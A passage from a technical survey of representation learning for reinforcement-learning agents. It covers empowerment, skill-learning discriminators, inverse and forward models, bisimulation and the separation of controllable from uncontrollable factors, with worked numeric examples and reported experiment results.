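GCL's features gave slightly lower prediction errors than ACF's but led to worse plans. *From Pixels to Factors* suggests that GCL may have lost information relevant to the task. A representation can be easy to predict because it leaves out something hard to predict, such as the passenger's location.

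#### Where ACF does not yet apply

ACF compares states only one step apart, so it needs each action's effect to appear immediately. When the cart on a rail is pushed, its position changes one step late, so the ratio would reveal only its velocity. Many robots and vehicles have the same delay.

All the tests used a small set of discrete actions. According to the paper, nothing in principle prevents the use of continuous actions, but the current losses would need some adaptation because they sum over every action and train a classifier for each. Continuous control also tends to involve the delayed effects that ACF cannot yet handle.

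Finally, the controllable factors must be visible in the observation. If the agent carried the key in a closed bag, or a wall hid the lamp, a single image would not determine the state, and the theorem would not apply. *From Pixels to Factors* leaves hidden factors and irrelevant visual variation to future work.

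## Empowerment as a source of representations

Inverse models and contrastive methods learn from the actions the agent happened to take. If the agent never pressed the lamp's switch, or pressed it only while cartoons were playing, the features may be wrong even with a good loss. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have over its future, so an agent that tries to increase it has a reason to seek out actions with different effects. The features it learns may then describe what it can control.

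### Counting distinguishable outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated the link between an agent's actions and its sensors as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing n actions, and receives it as a sensor reading n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that any way of choosing the actions can send:

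E(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ; sₙ | s)

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the sequence a₁, …, aₙ. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same reading, empowerment is zero. If every sequence has a certain outcome, the information equals the entropy of the outcome, which is greatest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes.

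A companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), applied this to an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. In the corner of a walled grid, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so the agent has fewer options:

| Starting point | Steps | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
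|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open floor | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Choosing every action equally often does not always achieve the maximum. In the corner, it would leave the agent in place three times out of five and send only 1.37 bits. Sending 1.58 bits requires the three actions that go nowhere to have a combined probability of one third. Klyubin and colleagues count actions with the same effect as one "logical action", so adding a second action for stepping right would not change the agent's empowerment.

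In the room with the television, the agent's five actions lead to five different results on open floor, so its one-step empowerment is again 2.32 bits. The television adds nothing to its empowerment, whether it loops or flickers, because the agent's actions don't affect the next picture.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the grid and calculated the agent's five-step empowerment. Far from the box, the agent could reach 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits. If it could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If it could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

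### A bound that an agent can train on

Exact calculation becomes impractical quickly. With five actions there are almost 10 million sequences of ten steps, and the agent would need to know the outcome of each one. Researchers therefore usually maximise a lower bound. For a single step,

I(a; s′ | s) ≥ E[ log₂ ( q(a | s, s′) / p(a | s) ) ]

where p is the agent's policy and q is an inverse model. The gap between the two sides measures how far q's guesses are from the true probabilities, and it closes when q is perfect.

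The agent in the corner has five equally likely actions. If it hasn't moved, the best inverse model assigns a probability of one third each to staying put and the two blocked moves. With this model, the bound equals the true value of 1.37 bits. A worse model that assigns 80% to staying put and 10% to each blocked move lowers the bound to 0.93 bits. Training q therefore improves the estimate of the agent's influence, and training p increases the influence itself.

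*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, a review of intrinsic motivations, traces the bound to Barber and Agakov. It describes how Mohamed and Rezende used the bound to approximate empowerment over fixed action sequences and how Gregor and colleagues moved to policies that react to what happens.

Reacting helps when actions are unreliable. Suppose each step fails half the time. The sequence "right, right, right" could leave the agent on any of four squares, but a policy of walking right until it meets a wall will almost always end at the wall, given enough time. A learned policy of this kind is called a skill, and a code z selects which skill the agent uses. Skill learning by mutual information works as follows:

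1. The program draws a code z, usually from a fixed distribution p(z).
2. The agent follows the policy π(a | s, z) from a starting state s₀.
3. A discriminator q(z | s₀, s₊) guesses the code from the starting state and a later state s₊.
4. The program trains the discriminator to guess better, and rewards the policy with log₂ q(z | s₀, s₊) − log₂ p(z).

With four equally likely codes, all the skills behave alike at first, so the discriminator gives each code a probability of ¼ and the reward is zero. If the skills eventually lead to four different corners of the room, the discriminator can always identify the code and the reward is 2 bits.

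The definition of capacity includes maximising over the distribution p(z), but p(z) stays fixed because, in practice, adjusting it can concentrate training on the few skills that already work. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), agents started with 50 equally likely skills, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold when training could also adjust p(z).

### Being able to do something and doing it

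The skills an agent has learned give only a lower bound on its empowerment, because better skills may exist. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "effective" empowerment, the information that a given set of skills carries, from "potential" empowerment, the maximum over all possible skills. Potential empowerment is a property of the state. In the paper's example, a hiker at the top of a mountain has high potential empowerment, and a set of routes down it has high effective empowerment.

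In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) used learned skills to estimate potential empowerment, then trained a second policy to reach states where the estimate was high. In Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, their agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. But the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, a skill for losing health would have counted as useful control. They warn that without such a restriction, an agent may gain empowerment by changing variables that don't matter.

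Their method therefore relies on people to choose which controllable variables count. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, similarly caution that if someone else defines the states, an agent that maximises empowerment may adapt to the peculiarities of that definition.

More control also does not necessarily prepare an agent better for future tasks. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in environments with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward, provided the possible rewards favour no particular direction. In a continuous state space, however, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still offer almost no ability to adapt. For example, a finely adjustable dial could provide any number of bits of empowerment even if turning it barely changed the reward.

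### InfoPower: what to store first

*Information Prioritization Through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses empowerment to influence which information a world model stores. A contrastive loss that matches each image to its own representation does not distinguish a robot's leg from a video playing behind it, so if the representation h is too small to hold everything, either could be lost.

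Their method, InfoPower, keeps this contrastive loss but requires the representation to meet a minimum standard of usefulness. With o for the image, r for the reward and a for the action, it solves

maximise Σ I(oₜ; hₜ), subject to Σ [ I(aₜ₋₁; hₜ | hₜ₋₁) + I(rₜ; hₜ) − Uₜ ] ≥ c₀

The first term in the brackets is the empowerment term, the second favours information about reward, and Uₜ penalises information that a forward model could not have predicted. While the sum is below c₀, training gradually increases the weight on these terms. An inverse model gives a lower bound on the empowerment term. The policy receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus when the inverse model can identify its actions.

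A theorem in the paper concerns the empowerment term alone. Let y be the smallest part of the state such that, once we know y, the rest of the state says nothing more about the last action. Processing a signal cannot add information to it, so

I(a; h) ≤ I(a; o) ≤ I(a; s) ≤ I(a; y)

An encoder that keeps only y reaches this limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that the objective "provably recovers" the controllable part of the state.

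The proof shows that such an encoder maximizes the objective, but not that it is the only one that does. An encoder that copied the whole state would do equally well, although the limited size of h makes that harder. An encoder can also reach the maximum while losing part of y, as the three-label encoder does in the ring of six rooms, and the objective shares this weakness with any one-step inverse model.

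The researchers tested InfoPower on simulated robots with natural videos in the background. About a third of the videos showed a similar robot moving by itself. On a task in which a two-legged robot has to stand, they varied how much of the 64-by-64-pixel image the video could occupy. The table gives the rewards after a million steps for InfoPower, for Dreamer, which reconstructs images, and for a contrastive version of Dreamer:

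| Size of the video | Dreamer | Contrastive Dreamer | InfoPower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 240 | 590 | 650 |
| 40 by 40 | 197 | 550 | 644 |
| 64 by 64 | 157 | 485 | 624 |

Enlarging the video reduced InfoPower's reward by 4%, contrastive Dreamer's by 18%, and Dreamer's by 35%. InfoPower also scored highest on a measure of how closely distances between representations matched distances between the simulator's true states. But the paper is inconsistent about whether a close match should raise or lower that score, so the rewards are better evidence.

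InfoPower did much worse when the background resembled the agent. On a walking task, its score fell from 972 with greyscale driving videos in the background to 278 with another walking robot always behind the one it controlled. The best alternative scored 164 with the robot background. Removing the empowerment bonus from the policy slowed learning, mainly in the first 200,000 steps and on tasks with rare rewards. Since InfoPower also learns to predict reward, these experiments don't show which features it would learn from control alone.

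### What can be done from here, and how the agent got here

Bastankhah and colleagues study skill learning without any reward. They point out that a discriminator has to encode two states for different purposes, and write it as

q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s₊))

The forward representation, φ, describes the starting state and has to capture what the agent can do from there. The backward representation, ψ, describes the later state and has to capture how the agent reached it.

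Their theory assumes that both representations are minimal, meaning that each keeps all the information that helps identify the skill and represents two states identically if swapping them would never change the discriminator's guess. The researchers justify this assumption partly by noting that many skill-learning methods use the discriminator's output as the representation, which leaves no hidden layer to hold other details.

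The locked door mentioned earlier shows how the two representations differ. Suppose one skill takes the agent to the door and another takes it to the far wall, and chance decides whether the door is locked. An agent at the door must have used the first skill whether or not the door is locked, so the two cases have the same backward representation. But the agent can go through only if the door is unlocked, so their forward representations are different.

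Conversely, two states can share a forward representation but have different backward representations. For example, if two trapdoors drop the agent into the same cellar, its future is the same whichever one it stands on, but different skills lead to each trapdoor.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a small environment where they could solve for the best skills exactly. From a state A, the agent could reach b or c, which had the same forward representation. When they forced b and c to also have the same backward representation, empowerment at A fell from 0.69 nats (about ln 2, or one bit) to 0. We would expect these values if the agent had two distinguishable options before the change and none after it.

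Most practical methods use a single encoder for both jobs. The result suggests that this can be harmful, although a network with one encoder may not impose such a strict constraint.

The backward representation is a natural way to describe goals. If every policy reaches two states in the same proportions, training an agent to reach one also trains it to reach the other. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine had earlier used this principle to learn "actionable" representations, by training policies to reach many goals and comparing the policies. According to Bastankhah and colleagues, skill learning produces similar distances without comparing policies explicitly. They prove upper and lower bounds on the distance between two states' backward representations in terms of how differently the available policies reach those states. The bounds require the discriminator's predictions to change neither too quickly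 nor too slowly as ψ changes.

### Relabelled actions

Two states may offer the same outcomes through different actions. For example, in one version of a game, A makes the character jump and B makes it crouch, and in another the buttons are swapped. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that a skill with positive probability under the best distribution does the same thing in both versions, and that the two versions have the same forward representation.

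This is because a skill that jumps in one version and crouches in the other produces a mixture of the futures of "always jump" and "always crouch". A mixture is harder to identify than either of its parts, so maximising empowerment gives the mixed skill zero probability. The theorem requires every action in one state to have a counterpart with exactly the same effect in the other state.

The experiment tested an easier case than the example. An agent moved through a maze in one of two rooms, and the observation included the room's number. In the second room, each action moved the agent twice as far, but the largest permitted action was half the size. The representations of matching positions in the two rooms quickly became similar. However, the researchers rescaled the actions without swapping them, so pushing right still moved the agent right. Reversing the directions in one room would be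 a more convincing test.

### When the background drops out

The main invariance theorem uses the division of the state into y, w and e, where e is irrelevant to control. It shows that at least one of the best sets of skills ignores e. Suppose a skill goes left when the television shows a cartoon and right otherwise. The proof replaces it with a skill that responds to imaginary pictures instead of the screen. These pictures match the ending that made the skills easiest to identify, so ignoring the real screen loses no information.

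Other optimal skills might still depend on the television. For example, a skill for staying in a corner could walk into either wall and choose between them based on the picture. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore also assume that policies are minimal, meaning that among policies that produce the same distribution of future states, they select one whose actions depend as little as possible on the current state. If every background state can also follow every other, they conclude that neither representation contains e.

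The final step is the same cancellation as for inverse models, with skills in place of actions. It is exact if the later state comes a fixed number of steps after the first, but the theorem uses a random number of steps. A looping television can then help to identify the skill, even though no skill affects it, because its pictures show how much time has passed. Suppose one skill takes the agent to a square and keeps it there, while another takes it through that square on the way to somewhere else. An agent on the square after one step could be using either skill, but after ten steps it must be using the first. The proof multiplies the probabilities for the agent and the background as if they were independent, but both depend on the same random number of steps. The conclusion does hold for unpredictable flicker, which gives no information about the time.

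Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025) had already studied skill learning with a fixed number of steps. Bastankhah and colleagues describe that earlier result as invariance to features that are uncorrelated over time, and present their own theorem as more general. Because of the clock problem, their theorem is safest when the number of steps is fixed.

### Testing the features against noise

The larger experiments used METRA, a skill-learning method with a single encoder, so they tested invariance to noise but not the difference between φ and ψ. The researchers added noise correlated over time to three environments: a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot, and a simulated kitchen that the agent saw as images. They then varied one input at a time and measured the variance of the representation.

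The variance was at least about 1,000 times greater for the control-relevant inputs than for the noise. Since variance is a squared quantity, the features typically moved about 30 times as far. In the maze, a linear readout of the features recovered both coordinates almost perfectly.

The researchers also froze the encoders and trained new agents on top of them to earn rewards. In all three environments, these agents did substantially better than agents that received the raw, noisy observations. This shows that the features were useful, but an agent with raw observations is a weak comparison, because it has to learn from reward alone to ignore the noise.

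The theory requires minimal representations and policies, but METRA has no explicit penalty that enforces this. To check whether small networks had accidentally limited the information, the researchers enlarged the policy network from two layers to five, used an eight-layer discriminator, and increased the skill code from 2 numbers to 16. The features still ignored the noise. They also ignored it when the noise was uncorrelated over time in training but correlated in testing. None of this noise could serve as a reliable clock, so the results don't show what would happen with a looping television.

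### Who chooses the data?

AC-State, the multi-step inverse model described earlier, has a guarantee that the encoder can drop the background, but it holds only if the agent's actions did not depend on the background. Bastankhah and colleagues tested what happens when the actions do depend on it. They added one noise variable to a maze and collected data with a policy that combined two pushes, one towards a fixed goal and one whose direction and strength depended on the noise.

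When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, AC-State's features encoded little of it. At 60% and 20%, they encoded progressively more. Encoding the noise is correct for the training task in these cases, because the noise helps predict the action. An agent that learns skills collects its own data, and in these experiments its policies learned to ignore the noise without being instructed to.

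The comparison shows that AC-State depends on how actions are chosen, but it does not show that skill learning is better in general. The experiment deliberately breaks a condition of AC-State's guarantee, one that random actions would satisfy. However, random actions may rarely reach important parts of the environment. A version of AC-State that plans its own exploration addresses this, but it needs a finite set of states. The researchers say that AC-State may match or beat skill learning where its assumptions hold.

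They also tested a reward-based bisimulation method. When the noise was correlated over time, the method's forward model learned to predict the noise, and the features became sensitive to it. When the reward depended only on the agent's x coordinate, the features became much less sensitive to y.

### Control-relevant factors that go missing

Ignoring the background is useful only if the representation keeps what matters. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that even φ and ψ together can fail to do this. Suppose the agent is equally likely to arrive in state H or state K whatever it does, so the two share a backward representation. In each state it has three actions:

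| Action | From H | From K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always leads to J | always leads to J |
| 2 | always leads to L | always leads to L |
| 3 | J 20% of the time, otherwise L | J 50% of the time, otherwise L |

The agent sends the most information, one bit, by using only the first two actions. These work identically in H and K, so the forward representations are also the same. A task that required action 3 would reveal the difference between H and K, but an agent maximising empowerment has no reason to use an unreliable action when it has reliable ones.

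The backward representation alone is enough under two stricter conditions. The control-relevant part of the state must change deterministically, and for any two of its values there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach either one in exactly n steps. The best skills then include one that leads to each value, so the discriminator can always tell them apart. The researchers solved 50 random five-state environments that met these conditions, and no two states had the same backward representation.

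These conditions are restrictive because the control-relevant part includes w, which in the room is the door and its timer. If w changes deterministically, its value after n steps depends only on its starting value. The agent then cannot reach two different values of w from the same starting point in the same number of steps, so the conditions can hold only if w never varies. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's position and the lamp in a room with no timed door, but not the door's timer. The forward representation may still record whether the door is open, because that changes what the agent can do next.

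The whole analysis also assumes that the agent observes the complete state. Bastankhah and colleagues leave hidden factors to future work.

### Recovering the state up to a linear map

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more specific result for one method, contrastive successor features (CSF). In CSF, each skill z is a vector of length 1, and the discriminator has the form

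q(z | o, o′) ∝ p(z) exp[ (φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z ]

The policy's reward is the same inner product, (φ(o′) − φ(o)) · z. This reward trains each skill to move the representation in its own direction, and the encoder learns to make those directions easy to tell apart.

The theorem gives φ(o) = As, where s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. A linear readout can then recover every true factor, but an individual feature may still mix several of them, as x + y and x − y do.

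The result needs several assumptions:

- The skill vectors point in enough different directions to span the state space.
- Each skill changes the true state mainly in the direction of its own vector, with random variation around it in a particular bell-shaped pattern.
- Over all the skills together, every direction of change is equally common.
- An ideal discriminator can identify the skill from a single change.
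- Each observation determines the state, and training finds the best possible solution.

These rule out a television that the agent cannot affect, since some direction of change would then have nothing to do with the skill. Reizinger and colleagues can promise to recover the whole state because their theorem covers environments in which skills can move every factor. Bastankhah and colleagues promise to discard part of the state because their theorem allows for factors that skills cannot move.

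The evidence for the second and third assumptions is indirect. Reizinger and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which changes in CSF's learned features followed the required patterns, but the assumptions are about changes in the true state. Training could produce these patterns in the features even if the environment lacked them.

The experiments are encouraging nonetheless. In three simulated robot environments where the agent received the state directly, a linear map from the features recovered the true state well. The encoder could have copied its input, but the loss did not explicitly require it to preserve all the information. For a four-legged robot observed through images, the features still matched the state well, but changes in the features matched changes in the state only moderately.

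Reizinger and colleagues also varied the number of skills. In theory, a limited set is enough if its vectors span the state space. But the four-legged Ant robot explored less, and its features matched the true state less closely, when it trained with a small fixed set than when it drew new skills throughout training.

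## What control-based representations leave out

Control-based methods tend to leave out things the agent cannot control, such as a television playing in the room. This helps if the television is only a distraction, but causes trouble if a later task involves it.

### The argument for dropping everything else

The case for keeping only control-relevant factors runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers often have to train a representation before they know which rewards the agent will have to earn.
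2. The agent's actions can change only controllable factors.
3. So a factor that neither responds to the actions nor alters their effects cannot make one action better than another.
4. Such factors are therefore noise, and the representation should drop them.

The reward is often unknown in advance, which is a fair objection to reward-based features. But this also counts against leaving out the television, because the reward might turn out to depend on it.

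Factors that an agent cannot control can still affect which action is best, even though actions, by definition, change only controllable factors. A driver cannot control a traffic light, and the light's colour has no effect on what the pedals do, but it determines whether the driver should stop.

How weather matters to an agent depends on the task. Wind is control-relevant for a sailing boat because it changes where the boat goes. Rain affects whether a car's headlights should be on, even though it doesn't change what the headlight switch does.

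### A counterexample

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, turned this objection into a proof. They call a representation φ sufficient for a reward if

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A training objective is sufficient only if every representation that maximises it passes this test.

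Inverse models maximise I(aₜ; zₜ₊ₖ | zₜ), the information that a later representation gives about the action when the current one is known. A representation can maximise this information and still leave out what the agent needs to choose the best action. In one example, two states, s₀ and s₁, have the same immediate reward, but action a₀ leads to a high reward from s₀, while action a₁ does from s₁. The next state always reveals which action the agent took, so the encoder can give s₀ and s₁ the same code without losing any inverse information. An agent that receives only this code has to act the same way in both states, so it earns half of the best possible return.

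A car waiting at a traffic light has the same problem. Suppose the light is red or green equally often, and the driver makes a single decision:

| Light | Reward for driving on | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| green | 1 | 0 |
| red | −1 | 0 |

The car's positions before and after show whether it drove on, so an inverse model can infer the action without the light. A driver who sees the light can earn an average reward of ½, while one who can't see it averages 0 under any policy.

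Rakelly and colleagues proved that also training the encoder to predict the immediate reward isn't enough, because the encoder can still merge states with the same immediate reward. While the car waits at the line, its reward is 0 whether the light is red or green. The colour affects only a later reward, and only if the car drives on.

The repair may still help in practice. Once the car is on the crossing, its reward depends on the light, so the encoder has to record the colour there. Having learned to do this, it may also detect the colour in pictures of the waiting car, but the objective does not require it to.

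The researchers also tested a simple game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on their features. The agents that used inverse-model features learned more slowly and reached lower scores, and a decoder could not recover the fruit's position accurately from those features. Random coloured circles in the background made the difference larger. Collecting the data with a skilled player instead of a random one did not solve the problem.

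An action-conditioned forward objective, I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ, aₜ), did keep the fruit. Rakelly and colleagues proved that it is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. However, it keeps everything predictable, including a looping television, and they conjecture that no smaller representation would serve every task. The guarantee fails if the reward depends directly on the action. Suppose the television shows random pictures and the agent earns a reward for pressing the switch during cartoons. The present picture doesn't help predict the next state, so the forward objective can drop it, but the agent needs it to decide when to press.

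A controller can score poorly even when its representation contains the information it needs, which is why the test with the decoder matters. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, divide a controller's shortfall into three parts: missing information, a restricted set of decision rules, and imperfect training. Only the first requires a different representation. They also point out that checking merged states in pairs can miss a conflict. If the best actions are A or B in one state, B or C in another, and A or C in a third, every pair of states shares a best action, but no action is best in all three.

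### Limiting the claim to some rewards

Defenders of control-based representations can reply by restricting the tasks. Bastankhah and colleagues claim sufficiency only for rewards of the form R(x, e) = R(x), where x stands for the control-relevant factors and e for the rest. In these tasks, e affects neither the reward nor the future of x, so the best policy can ignore it. A representation that captures all of x is then enough, although their proof that empowerment produces one needs the strict conditions described earlier.

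A representation that keeps only what the agent can control leaves out information needed for tasks such as obeying traffic lights or catching falling fruit. Suppose a room has a lamp the agent can switch and a television it can't control, which plays a loop of pictures. The agent's task is to keep the lamp on only while the television shows a night scene. If half the pictures are night scenes and the loop starts at a random point, an agent whose representation omits the television will have the lamp right only half the time on average.

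The restriction can be loosened slightly if the reward is a sum, r₁(x) + r₂(e). No action affects e, so the expected total of r₂(e) is the same under every policy. For example, an agent that gets a bonus whenever a cartoon appears on a television it can't control can ignore the television.

The restriction also matters less if the agent can observe the consequences of its actions. Suppose the screen in the fruit game displays the score. The score is controllable because its future depends on how the agent moves the paddle. The fruit is then control-relevant, because its position affects how those moves change the score. A method guaranteed to keep all control-relevant factors would keep the fruit, but a one-step inverse model could still drop it.

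### Two parts, one for each kind of factor

Instead of discarding what the agent can't control, an encoder can store it separately. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, trained an encoder with two groups of outputs, c for controllable features and u for uncontrollable ones. The training combines four losses:

- **An action-conditioned predictor** estimates the next c from c, u and the action. It needs u because walls, for example, affect where the agent can go. Its error does not adjust u through this input, which discourages u from storing controllable features.
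- **A state-only predictor** estimates the next u from u alone. Anything that depends on the action is hard to predict this way, so training tends to remove it from u.
- **A contrastive loss** pushes the representations of different observations apart, which prevents collapse.
- **An adversarial loss** trains another network to predict u from c, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail.

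The adversarial loss is useful when c has more features than it needs to represent what the agent controls. Knowing the action doesn't help predict how fruit falls, so the action-conditioned predictor does nothing to keep information about the fruit out of c. In a version of the fruit game with a falling ball, the researchers gave c two features, although the paddle's position needs only one. With the adversarial loss, the ball had a negligible effect on c, and u tracked the ball.

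Kooi and colleagues also trained the encoder on randomly generated mazes, from more than 25 million possible layouts. It encoded the agent's position in the controllable features, c, and the walls in the uncontrollable features, u. When they replaced the action-conditioned predictor with a one-step inverse model, the separation became less precise, and agents trained on the features did badly. They suggest this is because an inverse model cannot identify which blocked move an agent in a dead end tried, whereas a forward model can correctly predict that none of the blocked moves will change the agent's position.

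Separating the controllable features, c, from the uncontrollable ones, u, made planning simpler. Since the walls never move, the planner could hold u fixed and predict only c. Planning three steps ahead this way, the agent found a key in the maze more efficiently than agents without planning, including one that learned its features from reward.

The environments were simple, and Kooi and colleagues chose the size of each part with some knowledge of what it had to hold. They also tuned the method by inspecting plots of the features. They expect the boundary to be less clear in complex environments, where controllability may be a matter of degree. *Iso-Dream*, by Pan, Zhu and colleagues, applies a similar separation to world models and is motivated by driving.

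### Four groups, divided by control and reward

If the reward is known, researchers can also divide the factors by whether they affect it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, give the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | the curtain | a bird that the moving curtain scares away |
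| **Uncontrollable** | the weather | a distant plane |

They argue that the person needs to consider only the curtain, because opening it is best in any weather.

Their full world model has a signal part, which the policy uses, and two noise parts. One noise part evolves by itself and can only add to the reward or subtract from it. The other can respond to anything, but affects neither the reward nor the other parts. A model could satisfy these rules by storing everything in the signal part, so the loss makes information more expensive there:

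L = prediction error + α (K_signal + β K_noise₁ + β K_noise₂), with β below 1

The prediction error covers both images and rewards. Each K measures how much the observations change the model's expectations about that part.

The model has to store the traffic light as signal rather than in either noise part, even though the light is uncontrollable, because its effect on the reward depends on whether the car moves. This makes the model safer than the paper's summary of useful information as "both controllable and reward-relevant", which would exclude the light. Even the curtain example does not quite fit the additive rule, since the sunlight let in depends on the brightness outside multiplied by how far the curtain is open. The person can ignore the weather only because more brightness never makes it better to close the curtain. Someone trying to keep the room at a steady brightness would have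 to look outside.

In one experiment that closely resembles our room, a robot had to press a button that turned a television screen green while the television played unrelated videos. The signal part tracked the robot's arm, the button and the greenness of the screen, but not the videos' content, the flickering lights or the shaking camera. However, the main experiments used a simpler model that separated only controllable from uncontrollable factors. The full version took longer to train and sometimes did worse. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) later described the method's performance with distractions as moderate, with higher variance.

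#### Keeping uncontrollable factors that affect reward

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the policy should receive every factor that affects reward, controllable or not. A driver, for example, needs to know about the surrounding cars as well as the speed of their own. The paper's method, IFactor, learns four groups of factors, divided by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect reward, and gives the policy the two groups that affect reward. It relates features to total future reward given the actions, not just immediate reward, so in principle it can detect that a traffic light matters while the car is still waiting.

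Each learned group provably matches the corresponding true group up to an invertible function, but the features within a group may still be mixed. The proof assumes that the observation and future reward together determine all the hidden variables, including any other influences on reward, through a smooth, invertible function. It also assumes that this function is not linear and that no hidden variable affects another within the same time step.

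"Controllable" here covers only what an action affects in one step. In a task where a cart balances a pole, IFactor classed the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because a push affects the pole one step after it affects the cart.

In the robot experiment, which Liu and colleagues repeated, a policy that used both reward-relevant groups did better than one that used only the controllable group, and adding reward-irrelevant features worsened performance. But the two reward-relevant groups together represented the robot's arm and the button, both of which the robot can move. The result therefore supports keeping factors that respond late to the robot's actions, but provides little evidence about factors that never respond.

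#### Adding the split to a trained world model

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) added four groups to a pretrained world model with 350 million parameters. They kept its image encoder fixed and retrained the part that predicts the future. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning improved from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants with a changed background, object or maze. In four new environments, neither the original nor the modified model did meaningfully better than random actions.

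When the researchers changed only the background, most of the resulting change appeared outside the reward-relevant groups. The split by controllability is less reliable. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the action, but all four are computed from the whole current frame, which shows the agent's position, so this design allows an "uncontrollable" group to store that position. Kooi and colleagues' state-only predictor discourages this because it must predict the next features without the action as input.

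### Reward-based bisimulation

The original form of bisimulation, unlike action-bisimulation, compares states by the rewards they lead to. It therefore keeps an uncontrollable factor when the reward requires it, and drops a controllable one when the reward does not. The table compares what each approach would ideally keep in the room, assuming that the night scenes come in no regular order:

| Representation | Position | Door and timer | Lamp | Television |
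|---|---|---|---|---|
| All control-relevant factors | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Bisimulation, task: reach a corner beyond the partition | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Bisimulation, task: light the lamp during night scenes | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |
| Separate controllable and uncontrollable parts | kept | kept | kept | kept |

An agent with control-relevant features could switch the lamp on when asked, but could not match it to the television.

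Control-based representations and bisimulation are closely related when the reward depends only on the control-relevant factors x. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that any bisimulation for such a reward can be simplified to one that ignores the other factors, e. A representation that keeps all of x then works for every such reward, whereas a bisimulation for a single reward may merge states that differ under another.

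Bisimulation is also hard to learn from images. Wang, Du and colleagues note that practical versions usually compare states only under the agent's current policy, which loses the theoretical guarantee. They tested one such method, DBC, on three simulated-robot tasks. Adding video backgrounds reduced DBC's average reward by 37% (from 297 to 188), Dreamer's by 73% (from 849 to 228), and that of their own method by 25% (from 801 to 598). DBC lost a smaller share of its reward than Dreamer did, but its reward was low even without the video backgrounds. Unlike the other two methods, DBC did not learn a world model, so its low scores are weak evidence against bisimulation itself.

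## What the action space can and cannot determine

An agent's sensors limit what its representation can contain, and its actions help determine how much of that information a control-based method keeps. For fixed sensors and environment laws, let P_A be the set of functions P(s′ | s, a), one for each action a in the action space A. Every control-based objective depends on P_A, so changing A can change which encoder scores best, even if the camera and the room stay the same. For example, if the agent can no longer switch the lamp on or off, encoding the lamp no longer helps an inverse model.

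Renaming the actions or adding a duplicate of one does not change P_A. Several encoders may also be equally good for a given action space, and the choice between them then depends on something else, such as the policy, the time horizon or the network's initial weights.

### How much one action can reveal

However rich the environment, a single transition can reveal only so much about the action:

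I(a; s′ | s) ≤ H(a | s) ≤ log₂ |A|

where |A| is the number of actions. The limit is 1 bit for two actions and 4 bits for 16, and doubling the number of actions raises it by only one bit. One-step empowerment can't exceed this limit. Nor can the amount by which an inverse model lowers its loss, so with two actions each transition gives the encoder at most 1 bit's worth of reason to record what the action did.

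Duplicate actions don't raise empowerment, and they can reduce what a random agent learns. Suppose 13 of 16 actions move the agent right and the other three move it left, up and down. The four different effects could convey 2 bits, but an agent that takes all 16 actions equally often moves right most of the time and conveys only 0.99 bits. In its MazeBase tests, *Independently Controllable Factors* gave the agent a second "up" action to make the factors harder to separate.

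Over n steps, the agent can choose between |A|ⁿ sequences of actions, which could carry up to n log₂ |A| bits. Two actions over ten steps give 1,024 sequences, as do 32 actions over two steps. So a few actions over a long horizon can match many over a short one, but they often fall far short because different sequences lead to the same place. For example, an agent on an open grid that can move in four directions or wait has about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps, but these lead to only 841 squares and so carry at most about 9.7 bits out of a possible 46.4.

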